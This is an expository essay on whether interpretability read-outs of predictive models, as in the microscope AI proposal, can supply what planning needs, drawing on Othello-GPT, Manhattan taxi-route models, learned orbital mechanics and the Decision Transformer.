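# Whether interpretability tools that read out model knowledge can support agentic planning

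## The microscope AI proposal and what a plan requires

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting useful knowledge out of advanced AI without building machines that act on their own. People would train a neural network to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and apply that knowledge in their own decisions. Interpretability is the field of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained network gets from its inputs to its outputs.

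The proposal depends on a contrast between predictors and agents. A predictor is trained only to forecast data, such as the next word in a text, move in a game or frame of a video, and is not rewarded for the effects of its forecasts. An agent chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal and adjusts to their results. Much of the worry about advanced AI, and much of the commercial interest in it, concerns agents. If people could get whatever they need to plan well from a predictor, they might not need an agent.

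Evan Hubinger (2019) described microscope AI in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long exchanges with Olah, who then led Clarity, an interpretability team at OpenAI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the mental tasks people can.) Hubinger warned that the account was his own interpretation, but Olah commented on the post that it was pretty accurate. Olah added that the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the name.

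Olah's starting complaint, he told Hubinger, was that AI safety researchers talk a lot about avoiding a race to the bottom yet seem to have accepted that somebody has to build agents. He accepted most of the writer Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete other designs by default, but saw no law compelling anyone to build them. He also thought that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, could cause a much wider range of accidents than models trained in other ways.

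His alternative was to train a predictive model on data, inspect what it had learned, and use those insights to guide action, "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". The automated option is a significant concession, because software that turns knowledge into actions, observes the results and acts again is an agent by the definition above, wherever its knowledge came from.

### Microscopes and oracles

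In AI safety, an oracle is a system built to give useful answers. Olah's example was Google Translate. A user types in a sentence and gets a translation, but learns nothing about why it came out that way. A microscope on the same network would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge the network had to learn in order to translate. A linguist could use it to look up, for example, how the network separates two senses of a word.

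In an earlier essay that Hubinger quotes, Olah compared a neural network to a telescope. Astronomers learn a little about the telescope from its images, but much more about the stars. He went further, claiming that understanding a model has to imply understanding the data it works on. Other researchers now dispute this.

Ofer, a commenter under the post, pointed out that developers have to train a microscope too, on some task such as guessing the next word, so only the way people use it afterwards sets it apart. If that is right, calling a model a microscope does not make its training safe. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, thought the important safety feature was that the system does not model the downstream consequences of its own outputs, which rules out manipulation and deceit. An agent cannot have this feature, since a robot cannot vacuum a floor without modelling what its motor settings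 will do. An oracle may or may not have it. Byrnes thought the way to secure it was for people to build the interface themselves, separately from the training objective, and he considered interpretability tools about as good an interface as any. He left open whether there is a safe way to train a strong enough world model in the first place.

### Could microscopes compete?

Hubinger reports that Olah generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, and was mostly betting on other uses of interpretability, such as auditing a model before its release. Olah kept some hope that the machine learning community might turn away from agents and towards understanding its own models. Hubinger added that even without such a shift, the largest AI coalition might be able to stick with microscopes for quite some time if the interpretability tools were very good and it had a strong lead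 over the next coalition.

Hubinger (2020) gives a fuller analysis in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. The microscope in that paper is narrower than the one in the post. Developers must verify that the predictor is not performing any optimisation, though Hubinger doubts that anyone could clearly define what counts as optimisation. The knowledge goes to human decision-makers, and he does not mention an automated route. He then considers training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead, and performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished product would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

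Hubinger thought the prospects for training looked favourable, because the success of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text predictor, suggested that powerful predictors would be worth training. Nothing since has made large predictors look like a poor investment. He left open how much work it would take to extract what they had learned, and expected this to depend heavily on the tools available. Using a microscope therefore requires a research project after training, whereas an oracle can be asked questions as soon as training ends.

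Hubinger called performance "perhaps the biggest question mark". Without agents, it depends on whether better human understanding is enough by itself. It might be enough for jobs that require a small number of high-quality decisions, such as running a company or doing AI research, where keeping a human in the loop costs little and better knowledge might be all that the human lacks. Human deciders could even command a market premium because other people find it easier to negotiate with them. But microscope AI is unlikely to deliver fine motor control, and it would not help with low-level decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them costs too much. Hubinger suggested a partial solution, which is that people might use what they learn to build other, safe systems for those jobs.

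AI research fits only partly on the favourable side of this divide. Choosing a research direction is a rare and weighty decision, but carrying it out takes thousands of small decisions about code and experiments. Even a single decision can be hard to judge when its value depends on a long chain of later events, because a person then needs more than a list of facts about the present.

### The parts of a plan

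Reinforcement learning has exact terms for what such a person needs. In the standard setting, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out at length, a state *s* describes the situation at one moment, including whatever bears on what happens next. An action *a* is one of the options open in that state. The transition model, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), gives the probability of each possible next state *s′* once someone takes action *a* in state *s*. The reward, *R*(*s*, *a*), is a number for how good the immediate result is. A policy π is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation, and the value function estimates how much reward will follow from a state, counting later steps:

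*V*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) = expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, starting from *s* and following π.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come later. A planner, finally, is a procedure that compares possible action sequences with the help of a transition model and a score for outcomes. It can do this efficiently by working backwards from the last step, because the value of the best choice now equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it leads to:

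*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*) ].

The term "world model" is broader than "transition model". It covers a model's whole internal representation of its domain's state and how that state changes.

In this framework, the transition function describes the environment and the reward function describes the task, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey with the same title as Murphy's. This division suits microscope AI because a predictor can in principle supply the transition function while its user supplies the reward function. Someone who knows the environment also doesn't need to learn by trial and error, because the learning problem then simplifies into a planning problem, as *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. The planning problem can still be very hard. Murphy calls the exact solution "wildly intractable" when the decision-maker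 sees only part of the state, even with a perfect model of the environment.

Byrnes had asked for much of this in his 2019 comment. He hoped that Olah's team would extract features, the individual concepts that a network represents, and also the causal and compositional relations that counterfactual reasoning and planning require. He imagined an interface for searching causal pathways for ones that lead to a desired result. Hubinger replied that Clarity was working on such things. In the terms above, features describe a state, causal relations make up a transition model, and the search is a planner.

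A small invented case shows what each part contributes. A fishing cooperative has two seasons left on its licence, and the stock is healthy. In the first season the boats can take a heavy catch of 10 tonnes or a light one of 6. After a heavy catch the stock is healthy next season with probability 0.2 and otherwise depleted. After a light catch it is healthy with probability 0.9. In the second season the boats take all they can, which is 10 tonnes from a healthy stock and 2 from a depleted one. The cooperative wants as many tonnes as possible and counts both seasons equally, so γ = 1. The expected totals are:

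- heavy catch first: 10 + (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2) = 13.6 tonnes
- light catch first: 6 + (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) = 15.2 tonnes

The heavy catch earns a larger reward at first but a smaller total. Barto's handbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* gives the general rule that acting to maximise immediate reward can reduce access to future rewards and so lower the longer-term return.

If the cooperative plans from a read-out, the parts of the plan come from different sources. A read-out is information taken from a model's internals with an interpretability tool, rather than from the model's ordinary output.

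| Part of the plan | In the fishery | Source |
|---|---|---|
| State | Stock healthy or depleted | Read-out |
| Transition model | Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 | Read-out |
| Catch from each state and action | 10, 6 and 2 tonnes | Read-out |
| Available actions | Heavy or light catch | User |
| Reward | More tonnes are better | User |
| Discount factor | Both seasons count equally | User |
| Value function | 10 for a healthy stock in season two, 2 for a depleted one | Planner |
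| Policy | Light catch first, then all the boats can take | Planner |

Changing either the user's entries or the read-out's can reverse the decision. If the cooperative is in debt and values a tonne next season at less than about 0.71 of a tonne today, it should take the heavy catch. The cooperative can't work out how heavily to discount the future from knowledge about fish. The heavy catch is also better if the chance of recovery after it exceeds 0.4, so a read-out that gave only the direction of the effect (heavy fishing harms the stock) would leave the cooperative unable to choose.

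The source of the 0.2 can cause a worse error. The cooperative needs an interventional prediction, a forecast of what would happen if someone chose an action, not of what usually accompanies that action in the data. Suppose that skippers in the past fished heavily mainly in years of rich plankton, which also helps the stock recover. The records might then show a healthy stock after 60 per cent of heavy seasons, even though a heavy catch chosen regardless of the plankton leaves a healthy stock only 20 per cent of the time. A predictor trained on those records, with no data on plankton, would forecast 0.6, which would be accurate for seasons like those in the records. Using 0.6 in the sum gives the heavy catch a score of 16.8 tonnes, which leads to a bad plan despite the accurate forecasts.

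Anyone can do the fishery calculation on paper, but a plan with ten options at each of ten steps has ten billion possible sequences. People would need either a program to search them or a value function good enough to rule out most of them without examining them. They would also have to reassess the situation after each step, because a plan made in spring may not suit the fish stock in autumn. A read-out that takes a month to obtain would work for a fishery that makes one decision a year, but it would be too slow for steering a robot arm.

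### Finding information inside a network

Interpretability researchers look for a fact in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to recover the fact from the activations alone. For the fishery, a researcher would run the predictor on many past seasons for which a survey had established the stock's condition, record the activations, and train the probe to tell healthy stocks from depleted ones. If the probe does well on seasons held back from its training, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple procedure can recover.

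A network can encode information without using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) cites experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered to the model's behaviour. To find out whether a network uses a fact, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes accordingly. In the fishery example, they would take a season that the probe classifies as healthy, alter the activations until the probe classifies it as depleted, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the forecast catch drops from around 10 tonnes towards 2.

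A drop in performance is good evidence that the network relies on that representation, but it does not by itself show what operation the altered component performs. The result is harder to interpret if performance does not drop, because the network may have stored the fact without using it, or other components may have compensated for the change. Hu and colleagues report that when researchers disabled some components of language models, later components partly compensated. The result can also depend on how the experimenters alter the component.

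A planner can use a true fact about the stock whether or not the network uses it, so in that respect a probe may be enough. But intervening also lets a researcher query the network's transition model, if crudely, by altering the represented state and reading the new forecast. A probe for the present state does not reveal that model. Probes also require labelled examples, so researchers can use them to find only what somebody already knows how to name. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They break activations down into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. However, Hu and colleagues note that such a breakdown is not unique, so people must still work out which of the candidate features correspond to anything.

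In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) object to the whole approach because interpretability research interprets the model and not the world, so even a complete account of a network might explain only the network. After reviewing mixed results from proteins, gene regulation and planetary orbits, they conclude that the bottleneck is often the models themselves, which predict well without having learned the mechanism behind the data. They argue that explanatory structure has to be encouraged during training because researchers cannot simply extract it afterwards. This directly contradicts Olah's telescope analogy. Hu and colleagues take the milder position that a mechanism found in a network is a hypothesis about the world, which people must test with new experiments or data.

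The milder position fits a mixed record better, since some of the read-outs that Posner and colleagues review did match established biology. Planning also requires less than they expect of a scientific explanation. The cooperative needs the right probabilities for two actions, but it doesn't need to know the marine biology behind them. The objection from Posner and colleagues is strongest for actions that nobody has tried, because the data contain no frequencies for them and the accuracy of a forecast depends on the mechanism the model has learned.

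Any attempt to plan from a predictor therefore has to pass three tests, and can fail each of them separately:

1. Is the information there? The model must represent the state accurately and must hold, in some form, what would follow from actions that people might choose. A predictor trained on the skippers' records fails here.

2. Can a tool extract it? People need the transition probabilities as well as the features, precise enough to rank the options and early enough to act on them.

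3. Is it enough? *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) offers a minimum standard, which is that people respond to an insight with decisions they would not otherwise have made. Replacing an agent takes more than that. The decisions also have to turn out about as well as the agent's would have, at a speed and cost that people can bear.

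## Othello, taxi routes and orbits: whether a predictor's world model is accurate enough to plan with

Researchers can most easily check whether a predictor holds the information a plan needs by testing it on a small world where they already know every state and rule, such as a board game, a street map or planetary orbits. The results range from a nearly perfect read-out of a game board to laws of gravity that make no physical sense. Much of the difference seems to come from the training data and the design of the network.

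### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models), to continue lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols, one for every square on which a player can place a disc. The network was given no information that there was a board, that square C4 lies below B4 or that discs change colour.

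One version learned from 20 million synthetic games, in which a program made random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. In games outside its training data, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the championship version's 5.17 per cent, against 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers also trained a version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

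They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong on the synthetic version and 9.4 per cent on the championship version. Nonlinear probes trained on a network with random weights got at least 25 per cent wrong, so most of this accuracy came from what Othello-GPT had learned, not from the probe.

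*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes also work when squares are labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of by disc colour. The network represents each disc relative to the player whose turn it is, so the same black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" after every move. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy per square. If errors were independent across the 64 squares, the probe would read about 77 per cent of boards entirely correctly.

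To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, averaging 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues got similar results simply by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

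Othello-GPT therefore gives a planner more than the current board. Its predictions list the available moves, and feeding it a move and probing again reveals the resulting board, as a transition model would. But it does not estimate which moves are good. The synthetic games contain blunders as readily as strong moves, so the network could learn to predict them without telling the two apart. A planner would have to add a score, such as the difference in discs at the end, and a search that allows for good replies by the opponent. The game tree is far too large to search in full, so the planner would also need a value function for unfinished games. It could estimate one by playing each position out many times at random and averaging the results, but a copy of the rules would work just as well for this as Othello-GPT.

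Championship Othello games, like records of expert chess, contain evidence about good moves, but the model trained on them represented the board less accurately than the other version did. It was also trained on far less data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expert play.

Nanda and colleagues also noticed that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board. With few empty squares left, some simpler rule may be enough to predict legal moves. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

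### Manhattan and the problem with legal moves

If shortcuts can produce legal moves, a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence for an accurate world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

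They proposed two tests that look more than one step ahead. Both assume a domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

- **Compression.** Two different histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations. The researchers generate 30 continuations from the model after one history, and check whether the model gives every step a probability above 1 per cent after the other history. One violation counts as a failure.
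- **Distinction.** If two histories lead to different states, some continuations are possible after one and impossible after the other. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's own continuations that are real.

Their main example was a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and generated routes across it. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and transformers learned to predict the next direction. The first of three data sets used only shortest routes. In the second, the researchers varied street lengths to imitate traffic, and in the third, the routes were random walks.

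By the usual measures all three models did very well. Nearly 100 per cent of their predicted turns were legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths really were the shortest. A linear probe identified the current intersection in at least 91 per cent of cases. The new tests gave a different picture, and so did an experiment in which the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one:

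| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Turns replaced: 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk model's success at the 75 per cent substitution rate fell further, to 51 per cent, when each substitute was the legal turn that the model rated least likely.

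Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They generated routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections and used a program to build a map from them, following real streets where possible and adding new ones only when a route required them. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. They then took routes that were valid on the real map and corrupted them at random, at the model's own error rate. The map built from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors do not explain the distortions in the model's map.

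The detours matter most for planning. To compare actions, a planner has to predict the results of turns that the drivers in the data did not take. It also has to replan from an unexpected place when a road is closed. A model trained only on shortest paths has no examples of either. In its data, a turn east always accompanies a destination that is best reached by going east, much as heavy catches went along with good plankton years in the skippers' records in the fishery example. Random walks are more like an experiment because they include many turns that a sensible driver would reject.

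Othello shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.98 and a near-perfect distinction score for the synthetic version of Othello-GPT, but a compression score of 0.00 for the championship version. When they replaced 10 per cent of moves with random legal ones, 97 per cent of the synthetic version's games remained valid, compared with 5 per cent of the championship version's. This is a problem for planning with a predictor, because although records of skilled people contain the most evidence about which actions are good, they contain the least about what the other actions would have led to.

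### A better map than the routes suggest

All of these tests judge a model by its output, whereas microscope AI would use a read-out of its internals. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that this makes a large difference. A driver with a perfect map can still make impossible turns after losing track of where he is, and a map reconstructed from his route would look absurd. To find out whether the random-walk model had a bad map or had lost track of its position, they examined its activations.

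They found a good map in the activations. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections in test rides, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, that the taxi was there. An intersection's activation pattern also gave the exact set of legal turns there in 99.4 per cent of cases. To recover the streets, they trained a linear probe for each direction to predict which intersection comes next. The probes were right for 89.2 per cent of legal turns at intersections held back from training.

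The network also uses this map. When a taxi was one move from its destination, the researchers edited the activations to place it at another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then predicted the correct turn from the new position. It never did so without the edit.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to another cause. The network stores its thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation, which researchers call superposition. When the pattern for the current intersection is weak, another intersection's pattern can interfere with it, and the network then predicts a turn that is legal there but not at the current intersection. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1 per cent of the training distribution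 but 5.4 per cent of the test that produced the muddled map.

The compression test has the same problem. In all 146 pairs of histories examined, the activations gave the correct shared intersection for both histories, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors arose later, along the continuations. So a low compression score does not always mean that the network mistakes one intersection for two.

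When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection after every move, the share of rides without illegal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success under forced detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, but more than a quarter of those rides still failed. Either the correction was too weak or poor tracking causes only some of the failures.

The result is encouraging for microscope AI because a planner would not need the network to keep track of the taxi. An ordinary route-finding program can take the map from the read-out and count its own moves, so here the read-out could be more useful than the network's output.

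The map would still be flawed, because about one street in nine leads to the wrong intersection. If these errors were independent, a 20-street route would be entirely correct only about one time in ten. The method also needed labels for which intersection each taxi had reached. The researchers got these from the real map, so they were confirming a map they already had. The probe's success at intersections it wasn't trained on suggests that it could fill gaps in a partial map, but that is a smaller achievement than mapping an unknown city.

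The good result also depends on training on random walks. In the model trained on shortest paths, only 12.7 per cent of intersections passed the same 90 per cent threshold, and the probes recovered 23.5 per cent of streets. With simulated traffic, they recovered 12.2 per cent. The earlier probe's 91 per cent for the shortest-path model was an average over examples, which can hide poor results at quiet intersections. A planner could not use maps like these, even though the models containing them find the shortest route nearly every time.

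### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

Planets raise a harder problem because people want the model to learn a law that also covers situations outside the data. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to forecast where it will be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipse and applies to other problems too. Predicting where a spacecraft will go after it fires its engine requires knowing the forces on it.

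Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the positions of planets. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that they accounted for all the variation in the true positions. To find out whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers developed the inductive bias probe, which tests how a model generalises after fine-tuning, a little further training on a new task. Unlike the other probes here, it is not a classifier on activations.

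The procedure begins with a guess about the true state, such as the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers create many small data sets in which the answer depends only on that state, fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each, and look at the answers that the copies give for new inputs. In a domain with a finite number of states and yes-or-no answers, they calculate two quantities:

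respecting state = *P*( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x′*), given that *x* and *x′* lead to the same state )

distinguishing state = *P*( *m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x′*), given that *x* and *x′* lead to different states )

Here *m*(*x*) is a fine-tuned copy's answer to input *x*, and the probabilities are averages over the data sets. The researchers rescale both so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect. For orbits, where states vary continuously, they compare the model's answers with those of a simple model that receives the true state.

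The orbit model did badly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, but it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its answers. Newton's law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not contain the distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time from the answers of the model that had received the true state.

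The pull on a small planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its path around the sun hardly depends on that mass, so the path alone isn't enough to work out the force. This could have made the test unfair, but Vafa and colleagues allowed for it, and the model still failed. In our solar system, they scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest equalled one, and in the larger experiment they supplied two known forces from every test orbit.

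A more serious limitation is that fine-tuning shows what a model learns easily, not what its activations contain. On the inductive bias probe, a transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. An identical transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not helped the trained model use the board for new tasks. Yet a linear probe can read the board almost perfectly from a similarly trained network. A model that fails the inductive bias probe may therefore still allow a good read-out.

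Vafa and colleagues suggest that such models group states that have the same legal next moves. When they fine-tuned game models to output the whole board, the board was often wrong but had the right set of legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues saw the same grouping among intersections in the taxi model and consider it useful, because a network that confuses two such intersections will still predict a legal turn. The grouping is less useful for planning, since two Othello boards with the same legal moves can favour different players.

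### Building the structure in

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) extracted the correct law of gravity from a neural network. They trained a graph network, which computes an interaction between every pair of objects, on 30 years of NASA data for 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons). The network learned to predict each body's acceleration.

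The network has a good deal of physics built into it. One component takes the separation of two bodies and outputs a quantity that acts as the force between them. The network makes the forces on the two bodies equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires, and adds up all the forces on each body. It then divides the total by an adjustable number for that body, following his second law (force equals mass times acceleration). The network learned these numbers during training, so it had to infer the masses as well as the force.

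After training, the researchers applied symbolic regression to the force component alone. The program tried more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law of gravitation. The formula predicted orbits better than the network did. The network's mass estimates were off by 9.1 per cent on average, and the error fell to 1.6 per cent when the researchers refitted the masses using the formula.

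This comes much closer to what Olah described, because people ended up with something more useful than the predictor. They could add a spacecraft to the equations, choose an engine burn and calculate the result, although the data contain no spacecraft. The researchers knew where in the network to look because they had designed one part of it to represent the force. The network therefore had little left to learn beyond the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance. Lemos and colleagues say that the result was possible only because of the assumptions they had built in, and that scientists should treat formulas found this way as candidates for further tests.

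A reply to the 2025 orbit paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much weaker assumptions may be enough. Liu and colleagues attribute the transformer's failure to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network had no indication that neighbouring bins were close together. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates only roughly from the trained network's representation of these symbols, with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. Because the network did not represent distance accurately, it was unlikely to learn a law based on distance.

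They made three changes. They gave the network plain numbers instead of bins, and they added noise to its training inputs so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. Then they cut the history that it receives to the two most recent positions, and found representations of Newton's forces. A standard approximation helps to explain why:

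next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given a long history of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse to them and extend it. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so a network given only those needs the planet's acceleration, which is determined by the gravitational force.

The data in this study were simpler, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the network had no masses to infer. The choice of two positions also draws on prior knowledge of mechanics, but it is a far weaker hint than Newton's second and third laws. Researchers in a new field could try several lengths of history and test the resulting laws on fresh data. Both successes support the claim by Posner, Lei and Schölkopf that explanatory structure has to be encouraged during training. Training for accurate forecasts did not lead the network to Newton's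 laws over Kepler's, since either could produce them. Microscope AI would therefore require researchers to make some good guesses about the form of the answer before training.

### From small models to large ones

Apart from the planetary orbits, these worlds are tiny, with a finite number of states and no randomness. Beckmann and colleagues leave open what a network would need for more complicated worlds. The networks are also small, and the evidence on whether larger ones would give different results is limited and mixed.

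The Othello result also holds for other language models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models on Othello moves, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy on a test that uses no labels. This shows that larger networks can learn a board when trained on Othello, but not how well a general-purpose model represents one of the thousands of domains in its training text.

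Vafa and colleagues tested general-purpose models on seating puzzles. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "person B is two seats away from person C" narrow down who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it accepted the same further statements after both only 21 per cent of the time. The best of the eight models scored 53 per cent. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The researchers also had access only to the models' answers, and later work on the taxi model showed that a network with a good map inside it can still produce inconsistent outputs.

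More parameters did not help on the taxi task. In tests by Beckmann and colleagues, a model with 88 million parameters completed 77.5 per cent of rides under forced detours, while the original, with 1.5 billion, completed 63.1 per cent. The smaller model had the same 48 layers, but each was much narrower. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already reported that extra layers helped a lot on this task and extra width hardly helped. It also described training networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. With that addition, the share of streets that Beckmann and colleagues could recover from the small model rose from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent. The choice of training routes made a larger difference than either change, since no model trained on shortest paths came near these figures.

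The dependence on data seems the most likely of these findings to carry over to larger models, because it does not come from a lack of capacity. A larger network trained on the same shortest paths would still have no data on what happens after a wrong turn. Large language models are trained on much broader data, including people's accounts of their mistakes and experiments. For many subjects the data also includes the laws themselves, so a model trained on physics textbooks does not have to infer gravitation from orbits. But microscope AI would be most valuable where nobody has written the law down, and there a large model is in much the same position as the small one trained only on the planets' paths.

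## The Decision Transformer: choosing actions with a predictor trained on past behaviour

People who have records of others pursuing the same goal could train a predictor on those records and use it to estimate what someone who did well would have done next. They may then not need to read a map or transition probabilities out of the predictor. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that works this way. It performed well in video games and on simulated robots, but this approach produces bad advice when results depend on luck, or when the people in the records knew something the records leave out.

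### Asking for a high return

Chen and colleagues were working on offline reinforcement learning, where a system must learn a policy from a fixed set of records without trying anything out. Each record is a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one attempt at a task. The researchers replaced each reward with the return-to-go, which is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the attempt. They could calculate it because every attempt in the records had already ended. With *R̂* for the return-to-go, a trajectory looks like this:

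*R̂*₁, *s*₁, *a*₁, *R̂*₂, *s*₂, *a*₂, *R̂*₃, *s*₃, *a*₃, …

A transformer learned to predict each action from the items before it. To use it, someone enters the starting state and the return they want, and the model predicts the action that would accompany them in the records. A program carries out that action, subtracts the reward received from the desired return, enters the new state and has the model predict the next action. The model is trained only to predict actions, but it and the program together form an agent.

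In their simplest example, Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a small network of points. Each step before the goal earned a reward of −1, so the shortest path had the highest possible return. Given that return as a target, the model produced shortest paths, even though its training data included no expert demonstrations.

The model gets every state as an input and predicts only actions, so its training does not require a transition model. Training it to also predict states and returns did not improve its performance.

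The Decision Transformer was tested mainly against Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), then a leading offline method, which learns a deliberately cautious value function. It was also compared with behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions whatever their outcome. On simulated walking and running tasks from D4RL, a standard benchmark on which an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, CQL 63.9 and behaviour cloning 46.4. On four Atari games, it beat CQL in two, scored close to it in a third and fell far below it in the fourth. In another game, a player had to pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward in the third. After training on 10,000 random attempts, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time and CQL 13.3 per cent.

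Those results are now mainly of historical interest. Even in the original paper, cloning only the successful attempts did as well on the key game, at 95.1 per cent. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested a similar method on versions of the D4RL tasks where the whole reward comes at the end. They trained a small network to copy the best 10 per cent of attempts. It averaged 78.2, compared with 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, while using about half the parameters and a third of the training time. They argue that a reward given only at the end just marks which attempts were good, which a filter can also do. They cite earlier work against the Decision Transformer on tasks with frequent rewards, and ask whether it is ever the better choice for robotic tasks of this kind.

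Researchers have since combined the approach with older methods. Omori and colleagues cite a hybrid that adds a value function and consistently beats both the plain Decision Transformer and classical methods on D4RL. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this family of models a chapter, including several such variants. Researchers now use the original model more as a baseline than as a competitive method.

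### When success was luck

Suppose someone can choose between two options. A always gives a reward of 1. B gives 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 0.5. The records contain 1,000 choices of each, and about 50 of the choices of B earned 10. A Decision Transformer given a target return of 10 will therefore choose B every time and earn, on average, half as much as it would from A. More records would not change this, because the model is correctly predicting that anyone who earned 10 had chosen B.

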